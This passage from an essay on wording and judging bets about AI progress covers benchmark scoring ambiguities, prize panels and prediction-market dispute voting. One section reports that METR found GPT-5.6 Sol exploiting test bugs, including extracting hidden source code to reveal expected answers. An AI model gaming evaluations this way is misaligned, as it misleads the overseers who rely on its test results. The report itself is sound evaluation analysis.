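Another commenter noticed that the revenue thresholds required sales to fall by at least half, and asked how that fitted Remmelt's view that subscriptions might mostly hold up. Remmelt admitted that the criteria were "rather indirect". He expected losses to scare off investors, which would reduce spending on data centres and, in turn, Nvidia's sales. All of that had to happen in about a year and a half. He also said that he had asked for high odds, so there was a trade-off. I think it's reasonable for a bettor who can't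 get a better measure to ask for better odds instead.

The bet's wording was mostly careful. For example, a footnote keeps Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the bet even if the company renames the category or moves items out of it. But the Nvidia condition runs to "Q4 2026", which is ambiguous because Nvidia's financial year 2026 ended in January 2026. The post's opening line gives the end of 2026 as the deadline, so the condition fairly clearly refers to the calendar year.

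### Checking the odds that the rules create

A scoring rule can be perfectly clear and still make a bet much easier or harder than it sounds. In the image bet, a model had ten tries at each of five prompts and needed at least one correct picture for three of them. If a fraction *p* of its pictures are correct, and each picture is independent of the others, its chance of passing any one prompt is

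*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

and its chance of passing at least three of the five is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

A model that gets 5% of pictures right passes a prompt about 40% of the time and wins the bet about 32% of the time. A model that gets 20% right passes a prompt 89% of the time and wins the bet about 99% of the time, but with only one try per prompt it would win about 6% of the time. Two people could therefore agree that a model gets 20% of pictures right and still take opposite sides of this bet if one of them hadn't calculated the odds of winning.

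Real models do better on some prompts than others, which this formula doesn't account for. In Chen's test, DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%, which by the formula should almost guarantee a win. It lost because nine of the 11 were for the same prompt, about a cat. When prompts vary widely in difficulty, the rule is stricter than the average success rate suggests.

Unlike repeated tries, a long list of conditions lowers a bettor's chance of winning. If a bettor needs 14 conditions to hold, and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that all of them hold is only 49% (0.95¹⁴).

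Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander does combine its conditions this way, because he loses if any one fails. Manifold lists 17 conditions, for which the same calculation gives 42%. But the conditions are far from independent, since most of them hold in an ordinary economy and a large shock would break several at once.

Prices on two play-money markets give a rough idea of how much this matters. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* prices each condition separately, and in April 2026 these prices ranged from 71% to 92%. Multiplying them as if the conditions were independent gives deBoer about an 8% chance of winning. In February, the price for him to win on the market for the whole offer was 61%. The two markets had different traders and the prices are two months apart, but that can't explain most of the gap. The whole list can't be likelier than its least likely condition,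 so his chance can't be above 71%, and 61% is fairly close to that limit.

The weakest condition in deBoer's offer is that no "BLS occupational category" loses half its jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) groups occupations at several levels, from broad families to single occupations. One commenter assumed deBoer meant the broad ones. Another said that the bureau's manual uses "category" for narrower ones, and pointed to interpreters and translators as an occupation that AI already threatens. DeBoer could therefore lose because of translators in an otherwise normal economy, but he could also win with unemployment at 17%. One commenter refused to trade on the offer, arguing that its limits allowed enormous disruption while the jobs condition could fail without any.

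The list has a smaller problem with dates. The government publishes unemployment monthly and most measures of inequality yearly, so many conditions will have no figure for 14 February 2029. DeBoer could fix this by using the latest figures published by then. He could also fix the jobs condition by naming the level of the classification.

### Exact words or the spirit of the bet

DeBoer argued for economic measures partly to stop people from moving the goalposts. In the passage that Kling quotes, he also argues that an AI revolution of the kind its proponents promise should show up as lost jobs and soaring productivity. I find this second argument much weaker, because AI could change a great deal by 2029 without pushing GDP 35% above its 2026 level.

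Exact measures are most useful when the bettors barely know each other or the stakes are large. Anyone can look up the figure, and the judge has little to do. If the bettors rely on the spirit of the bet instead, the loser can nearly always interpret it in their own favour once the result is in.

But exact wording helps only if people pay attention to it. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a forecasting question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views read it as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. Investigators did find polonium. Tetlock points out that it could have got there in many ways, several of which the best forecasters had considered. A bettor can lose money in the same way, by betting on their side of a broader dispute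 without checking what the terms actually say.

The case for looser wording is that nobody can foresee every way a measure might go wrong. If OpenAI and Nvidia had both collapsed through fraud, a judge who could consider the purpose of the crash bet might have declared it void, whereas under the written terms Abramovitch would have had to pay. Looser wording may reasonably suit friends who trust each other, and people betting on something no statistic captures, who might let a panel with wide discretion decide.

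For most public bets I would use an exact test and add a sentence about its purpose. The growth bet includes a note that the peak rule is meant to exclude recession rebounds, which an arbiter could use in a strange case. If deBoer had added that he meant disruption across the whole economy, a judge would have known to read "category" broadly. An arbiter should use the purpose to decide between two possible readings, or to help replace a data series that has disappeared. I don't think the purpose should override clear wording, even when the result is silly, because then every clear term would be open to argument again. Bettors can protect themselves from silly results when they agree on the odds.

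### Payment

The bettors on growth wrote down who pays whom, but they set no deadline for payment and no rule for what happens if one of them dies before 2034. If MacAskill wins, Moll must send $40,000 to "a charity he chooses" that works on AI safety or similar risks, but "he" could mean either man.

Indexing the stakes to prices doesn't make the money equally useful whoever wins. If growth explodes, the winners may well be much richer, and $100,000 may matter less to them than it does today. MacAskill's choice of charity partly avoids this problem, since people working on AI risk might need money more in that world.

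The problem is worst for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because they can't collect if they're right. Bryan Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. He made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second one, with Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" there). Caplan has paid Colbourn $250. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn must pay him $500, adjusted for inflation.

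Under the terms of the 2017 bet, which Colbourn also accepted, the world hasn't ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". This settles whether uploaded minds or intelligent machines would count as survivors. But Caplan would win even if a catastrophe left only a few thousand people alive, although Yudkowsky would have been right about nearly everything that mattered.

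The length of a prepaid bet changes its odds. Suppose money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation. In four years Caplan's $250 would grow to about $304, so he breaks even with a 61% chance (304/500) of getting the $500. He should want the bet if he puts the chance of the world ending below about 39%. Over the 12 years of the Yudkowsky bet, $250 would have grown to about $449, and he would have had to put the chance of the world ending below about 10%. Caplan says the new bet is a much better deal for him. He adds that AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so people who fear it should also be more willing to bet now.

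Doubling the money in under four years is like charging at least 19% interest a year after inflation. A bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere has no financial reason to take Caplan's offer. Caplan teases the pessimists for not borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Caplan carries all the risk of not being paid, because Colbourn already has the money and the arrangement is meant to let him spend it.

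## Why one AI result can be read in several ways

The bettors on explosive growth could name one government series and leave the arithmetic to statisticians with no stake in the bet. Scores on AI tests are harder to use for settling a bet because they depend on the software around the model, how many tries it gets, what the tester counts as cheating, and which version of the test is used. Sometimes the tester is also the company that sells the model. Two people can therefore both claim to have won, even if they named a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a threshold and a date, which sounds clear enough for the clairvoyant.

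In the sample bets below, the optimist bets that an AI will reach the stated mark and the sceptic bets that it won't.

### The harness and the bill

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by playing. OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it that day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with another. If the optimist had bet that Astra would score at least 90% at launch, each side could have cited an official score.

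The harnesses differ in what they carry over between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. This difference affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

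OpenAI had already argued for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It complained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI thinks a test should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter suits bets about what a customer can get out of Astra, while the Standard harness is fairer for bets about whether Astra beats a rival.

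Journalists immediately mixed up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that a popular comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used different harnesses. TNW acknowledges there that it had printed the comparison too. Sol also scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, so a bet that Sol would reach 10% would depend on which games counted.

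Cost causes a similar problem. Suppose the optimist bets that Astra will score at least 60% on the Standard harness for under $30,000. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and only the run at maximum effort reached 60%, scoring 62.7% for $26,098. The optimist wins if the limit applies to that run alone. But all six runs together cost about $240,000, so if the limit covers everything the tester spent to get that score, the sceptic wins. The parties couldn't have guessed the best setting from its price, since maximum effort turned out to be the cheapest of the six.

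A bet that AI will play "as cheaply as a person" is even more ambiguous. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. A model that costs $1 a game is therefore cheaper than a person only if the bet counts the tester's pay rather than the brain's energy.

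### How many tries

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 private problems and two public ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, one through the web app and one with Epoch's usual software. The model solved six private problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six, so it solved eight (17%) across the two. If the optimist had bet on at least 15%, the sceptic would win on either run alone and the optimist would win on the two combined.

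Someone also has to decide how to count attempts that fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 48 problems, but Epoch marked three others wrong because the connection to the model kept failing, even after at least ten retries (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists such cases). The model's score is 18.75% with those three problems included and exactly 20% without them, so a bet on "at least 20%" would win only if they were excluded.

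"Can do" is ambiguous in the same way. METR, a research organisation, tests AI models on software tasks and times human experts on most of them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If the optimist bets that GPT-5 can do half of these tasks, he wins if one success per task is enough, because GPT-5 succeeds at least once on about two thirds of them, but he loses to the sceptic if it has to succeed every time.

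### What counts as cheating

METR summarises a model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it expects the model to complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

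Suppose the optimist had bet that Sol's time horizon would be at least 24 hours:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sceptic |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Optimist |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Optimist |

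METR considers none of these numbers robust, so the sceptic could also say there is no result to bet on. METR warns on its main results page that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which makes 24 hours a poor threshold for any bet.

The estimates are so far apart because of how METR calculates them. It models the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours as

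1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, imply that β is about 0.6. With that slope, a model that passes half of the 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of 16 hours. If it passes 70% of them instead, *h* rises to 16 × (0.7/0.3)^(1/0.6), or about 66 hours. METR really fits the curve to all its tasks at once, but only 31 of them take eight hours or more, so a few disputed runs on long tasks can move the estimate a great deal.

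Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the parties disagree about whether AI can do a programmer's job, since an employer doesn't want an answer copied from the test. It makes less sense if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, because a model that can hack its own test has shown some ability, though the 270-hour figure doesn't measure that ability. METR thinks Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models.

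### When the test changes

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February 2026, with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalized steep curves and so made strong models look better than they were. METR (2026) found that the fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and gave the new figure for Opus 4.6 as 11 hours 59 minutes.

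Two people might have bet on whether METR would report at least 12 hours for some model by 31 March 2026. The optimist won in February if the first published figure counts, but the sceptic wins by one minute if they go by METR's figures on 31 March. Neither could fairly complain about METR, which found and explained its own mistake. The one-minute margin means little, because in the same analysis, dropping the tasks that METR had made public would cut the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes.

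FrontierMath changed more, as Epoch replaced it with a second version on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Suppose the optimist had bet that a model would score at least 70% on Tier 4 by the end of June. The optimist wins on the new version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The sceptic probably wins on the original version, because only 31 of its 50 problems were sound, and a model that solved all of those and got no credit for the rest would score 62%.

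On 11 May, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review was finding fatal errors in about a third of the problems, but it had no corrected scores for another month. Anyone with a bet ending on 31 May would have had to wait or settle it with scores that Epoch no longer trusted.

Outsiders can also cast doubt on a test. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark in July 2026. If the original score stands, the optimist wins a bet on "at least 80%". But the result could change if the terms excluded faulty tasks and an audit found that a tenth of the tasks were faulty. If Fable 5 had passed all the excluded tasks, its score would fall to 78.1% and the sceptic would win. If it had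 failed them all, its score would rise to 89.2%. The parties would also have to decide whether to accept an audit by a competitor.

A tester can also stop measuring something people have bet on. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its ratings that April, so the question had no answer. Another asked for the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The review first gave 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, so the winner of a bet on whether the score would pass 70% would have depended on when the parties read the page.

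### Which model, and who tested it

Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions on safety grounds, and Anthropic offers an optional fallback that passes those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the fallback on, Vals AI, a testing company, got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals were counted as failures instead, the score was 55.56% (*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*). An optimist who had bet that Fable 5 would score at least 90% would win with the fallback and lose to the sceptic without it. The low score mostly reflects Anthropic's caution, though customers still can't get answers to the refused questions from Fable 5 itself.

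Whether a model is "publicly available" can change from week to week. After Fable 5 set its FrontierMath record, Anthropic suspended access to it because of a US government directive, ProPakistani reported. The optimist who bet that a publicly available model would score 85% on Tier 4 would win if the model only had to be on sale when it was tested, but would lose to the sceptic if it also had to be on sale at the deadline and the deadline fell during the suspension.

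Companies often publish the first scores for their own models. Epoch's survey review gives the best FrontierMath score as 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and 24% afterwards. Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's tests of o3, suggests that OpenAI's results may have differed from its own because OpenAI used better software, more computing power or a different set of problems. On a bet of "at least 20% by the end of 2024", the optimist wins if the terms accept OpenAI's own score, but loses if they require Epoch to have run the test.

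Epoch isn't wholly independent of OpenAI either, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems. A careful sceptic might therefore insist on using only the problems that Epoch keeps to itself, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on those. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives its Tier 4 score as 38% overall, with 25% on the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% on the 20 that it didn't. A sceptic who bet that the model would score below 50% would have won on the full set but lost on the secret problems, although with so few problems the gap may be due to chance.

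METR's test of Sol was also conditional on OpenAI's legal and communications staff approving the report. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions for them. But it advises readers not to treat the report as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

### The 2025 olympiad under three sets of terms

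In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former olympiad medallists it had chosen marked each proof independently and agreed on the scores. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, after the olympiad's own coordinators had marked the model's answers by the standards they use for students. Between the two announcements, the only evidence for an AI gold medal came from OpenAI's chosen markers.

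Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet required an AI built before the contest to be able to win gold "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". The grand challenge was an earlier proposal for an AI to win olympiad gold, and it required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day. Yudkowsky had called this requirement foolish and stood by his forecast only for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". But Christiano's summary of the bet doesn't mention that exception, and "etc." could be read as including the open-source requirement. On that reading Christiano would win, because both models were closed. He didn't argue this, and Manifold's market resolved to yes, according to the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

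Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem. His rule was to count problem 6 as the hardest, unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was a combinatorics puzzle about tiling a grid, and neither company's model solved it, as he had expected. One commenter had thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, because the rule might pick something easy for machines. Christiano took the worry seriously, but he already thought gold was a noisy measure too, since a contestant can sometimes win it by solving four problems.

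**azsantosk and Michael Vassar** bet $500 on Twitter, using Metaculus's conditions without the open-source requirement. The AI had to do well enough on the latest olympiad for "the equivalent of a gold medal". OpenAI's result probably met this, although Vassar could have objected to the markers. Google DeepMind's result two days later left him little to dispute, and azsantosk won under the terms. One reader had complained that the models would have trained on old olympiad problems, but the conditions only rule out using an old olympiad as the test, and human contestants practise on old problems too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had agreed to judge any disagreement, but the bettors' public exchange includes no ruling from him and no mention of whether Vassar paid.

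Neither result counts on the Metaculus question because of its open-source requirement. A forecaster who correctly expected an AI to reach gold standard in 2025 therefore got no credit for it on this question.

### What clearer terms cost

One or two more sentences in the bet's terms would have prevented most of these disputes. Each addition has a drawback, usually that it moves the bet a little further from the parties' disagreement.

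| Ambiguity | Clause | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | "Use the score from ARC Prize's Standard harness." | A model can fail for lack of memory that its customers would have. |
| Cost | "Count only the run that reaches the score, at list prices." | The parties ignore the money spent on failed runs. |
| Attempts | "The model gets one attempt per problem, and the tester repeats any attempt that a server failure interrupts." | Luck matters more than it would over several runs. |
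| Cheating | "An attempt that the tester marks as cheating counts as a failure." | The result depends on how much cheating the tester catches. |
| Version | "Use the version the tester is running when it publishes the score. Later corrections don't reopen the bet." | A mistake can decide the bet, as METR's figure for Opus 4.6 would have done. |
| Model access | "Anyone in the United States can buy the model on the day of the test, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer." | The bet ignores unreleased models, including both olympiad winners. |
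| Tester | "Only tests that Epoch AI runs itself count." | The tester may never get round to the right model. METR's results page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those it hadn't measured. |
| Olympiad | "A closed model counts, provided the olympiad's coordinators mark its answers." | The coordinators might refuse, and a capable model would then not count. |

The clauses total just over a hundred words, and no single bet needs them all. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have used only "a closed model counts". The loss of fit is harder to avoid, especially when each party has a good argument for a different reading. In that case, they could put half the stake on each reading. If the optimist and the sceptic had split their stake this way between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, with a threshold of 90%, each would have won one half on Astra's scores, and at even odds neither would have owed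 the other anything.

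## Who judges the outcome

Clearer clauses leave fewer decisions for somebody to make about a result, but they rarely leave none. If a run that involved cheating counts as a failure, someone has to say which runs involved cheating. Bettors have at least eight ways to settle such questions:

| Who decides | What they work from | How they decide | Appeal | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the bettors | The terms and the results | By their own reading | To a judge, if the bet has one | Reads close calls in their own favour |
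| A named third person | Whatever the bettors send | Alone | Rarely | Has vanished, or grown stricter, by the test date |
| A panel | Evidence from both sides, or its own test | By majority | Rarely | Members think alike, or nobody appoints them |
| Hired raters | Single items, with instructions | By counting ratings | A second group can repeat the work | Apply a looser standard than the terms |
| A published statistic | The figure alone | By comparison with the threshold | None, apart from official revisions | The series ends or changes |
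| Platform staff | The question's rules and users' complaints | Internally | To the same staff | Protect the platform |
| The question's author | Their own question and readers' comments | Alone | To moderators, on some sites | Loses interest, or has bet on the question |
| A vote | Arguments that anyone can post | By majority, sometimes weighted by holdings | Rarely | Large voters have money on the result |

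A bettor's own ruling is most convincing when it goes against them, as it did when Bryan Caplan graded an AI's answers to his own exam. Scott Alexander ruled in his own favor in 2022, but that ruling did not hold up after Surge's raters judged the same pictures.

Even an honest judge's standards can drift. Someone who would have called an AI-written obituary "engaging" in 2024 may find the same one stale in 2027 after reading hundreds of others, which helps the sceptic. Bettors can limit the drift by asking the judge to grade a few examples at the start and publishing the grades.

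### The Marcus–Brundage panel

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose a panel. On 30 December 2024 they bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new mainstream film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts;
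4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a non-expert;
7. write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, both fiction and non-fiction;
8. write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays;
9. make paradigm-shifting, "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries;
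10. turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check.

Most of the panel's power comes from tasks 7 to 9, which allow little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to do eight tasks, so even if it does all seven of the others, he still needs the panel to find work of prize calibre in at least one of these three.

The panel cannot use a statistic to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means. Even the Pulitzer depends on the judgement of a jury and a board, and excellent books lose every year. Requiring an actual prize would replace the panel's judgement with the board's, and the board might not consider a machine's book at all. It would also take too long, especially for science, where Nobel committees often wait decades. One reader suggested a blind test, in which judges read AI books mixed with unfamiliar prize-winners and try to pick out the AI's.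 That would be easy to score, but a judge might recognise a superb AI novel by a stylistic habit, and the AI would fail despite the quality of the book.

The terms of the bet between Marcus and Brundage give the judges broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone, take months, and decide how general a system is, since the tasks mustn't require ten completely separate systems. Each task should be feasible at a modest cost, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The bettors don't want AI to fail a task just because nobody tried it, so the judges may have to decide whether AI could write the required screenplay even if no AI has done so. If they want a demonstration instead, the terms don't settle who would pay for it. Ten attempts at the full limit would use $10 million of computing, far more than the $22,000 at stake.

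Another reader complained that the bet was open to cherry-picking, because one good legal brief might be a fluke. The terms require reliability for the tasks on novels and code, but not for the one on briefs.

Marcus first proposed several of the tasks for a wager with Elon Musk, which Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Musk never replied. Under its usual rules, the foundation would have decided the winner if the bettors couldn't agree. Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, require mutual agreement on the panel but have no fallback if they can't agree.

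Marcus and Brundage had still named no judges on the bet's page in June 2026, halfway through the bet, and there seems to have been no announcement since. When a reader asked about films with ambiguous endings, Marcus replied in the comments on Marcus and Brundage's post that he was not a judge himself, but would accept an answer that weighed both possibilities. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025, without knowing who the judges would be. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, but without judges nobody can officially score that prediction.

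### What three judges add

If three judges decide independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is therefore right about 90% of the time. Five such judges would be right about 94% of the time.

Most of this gain disappears if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that in three disputes out of four the answer is fairly clear, and each judge is right 95% of the time. In the remaining quarter, a shared assumption misleads them, and each is right only 35% of the time. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 81.5% of the time. In the disputes where the judges are misled, the majority is right 28% of the time, so a single judge would do better. This is a serious problem because bettors mostly need a judge for the hard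 cases. Three AI researchers with similar opinions of language models would be a poor panel for the bet between Marcus and Brundage, however expert they were, and the researchers might know little about screenplays.

Small errors also accumulate over ten tasks. Suppose the panel is right about each task 90% of the time, independently. If AI can do exactly eight tasks, the panel will count eight or more only about half the time. If AI can do exactly seven, the panel will wrongly award the bet to Brundage about 14% of the time. The errors hurt Brundage more because the panel has more successes to miss than failures to overlook.

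### The Turing test bet for 2029

In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on how to appoint a three-member committee to judge their bet, but didn't name its members. Each bettor either serves on the committee or chooses someone to serve in his place. Those two members pick the third, and if they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation appoints a person to represent his views. Marcus and Brundage could adopt the same rules by adding a paragraph to their terms.

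The committee then chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. In each trial, every judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Everyone may lie about their life history. Kurzweil sets out two tests, and the computer must pass both:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

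The ranking test is harder to pass than it looks. If a computer were so convincing that the judges could only guess, they would rank the candidates at random, and each would call the lowest-ranked one the machine. The computer would then pass a trial only 9/16 of the time, or about 56%, because it has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. In three independent trials, the same computer has about a 92% chance of passing at least one, 59% of passing at least two, and 18% of passing all three. The committee can decide how many are required, but if its two partisan members vote for their own sides, the third member decides alone, and the panel is no more accurate than one judge.

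Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he finds the money, although the foundation needn't run more than two before the final one. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* was still open in April 2026, with no result on its page. Forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025 on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* have put his chances lower, at 60%. That market pays out only when the foundation announces a winner, so traders are also betting on the committee's decision.

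### How the platforms decide

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides its outcome. That person knows what the question meant, but may have bet on it. Manifold runs some markets itself, including *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. If that market's result is ambiguous, a consensus of moderators may decide it, or it may end as "N/A", with no winner.

Metaculus staff judge the outcomes of its questions. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, also settles disputes itself, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. On both platforms, anyone who disputes a decision has to persuade the organisation that made it.

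Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, also had its own staff judge outcomes at first. In early 2022 it settled with an American regulator and began sending disputes to UMA, a separate service whose token holders vote on the answer. Mint reports that this helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform not subject to US rules.

On Polymarket, anyone can currently propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the result stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone can object by posting the same amount, which leads to a second proposal. If somebody disputes that too, the question goes to UMA. According to Polymarket's page about disputes, people then post evidence on the chat service Discord for at least 24 hours. UMA's token holders then vote for about two days. Each token is one vote, and UMA fines those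 who vote with the minority.

According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), token voting should make corruption unprofitable because buying enough tokens to control the vote would cost more than the attacker could win. But an attacker may already own tokens, and doesn't need a majority of all tokens if few other holders vote. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that in March 2025 one actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million market questionably. This was apparently the market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reports that Polymarket refused refunds after that market wrongly resolved to yes.

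The Journal's analysis found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. In nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the answer. One such voter, known as Scout, told the Journal that disinterested voters spend "five minutes max" on research. He may be right that a stake makes people work harder, but it also gives them a reason to favor one side. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA, though traders have no right to demand this.

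Polymarket plans to move new markets to a rebuilt system on 2 November 2026. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that the new system will be able to take results from other sources as well as UMA.

### Zelensky's suit

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The rules left the answer to "a consensus of credible reporting" and didn't define a suit.

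UMA's voters had ruled on a similar question in May, deciding that the outfit Zelensky wore to meet the American vice-president in Rome wasn't a suit. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The Defiant reported that the BBC and Reuters called this a suit. So did the New York Post and one of Polymarket's X accounts, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. Others pointed to the missing tie, or said that the jacket and trousers weren't a matching set.

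Someone proposed "yes", someone else disputed it, and the question went to UMA. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the vote shares for three disputes:

| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of votes | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The first two answers left the market open because Zelensky could still have worn a suit before the deadline. Polymarket settled it as "no" on 8 July. By then people had traded $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days (The Defiant, *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*). The market should already have been settled before those six days, so people were then betting on how UMA would vote rather than on what Zelensky would wear.

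Some losing traders called the result a scam, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation. "Yes" looks like the better answer under the rules, because the outcome depended on what reporters called the outfit and several leading outlets called it a suit. The main argument for "no" is consistency, since traders who knew about the May ruling could reasonably expect the same answer for similar clothes.

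The votes weren't independent, so the 93% result doesn't show that the holders overwhelmingly agreed. A holder who thought it was a suit, but expected most of the others to vote "no", would lose money by voting honestly. After the ruling in May, everyone could tell which way the others would probably vote.

### How often people dispute a result

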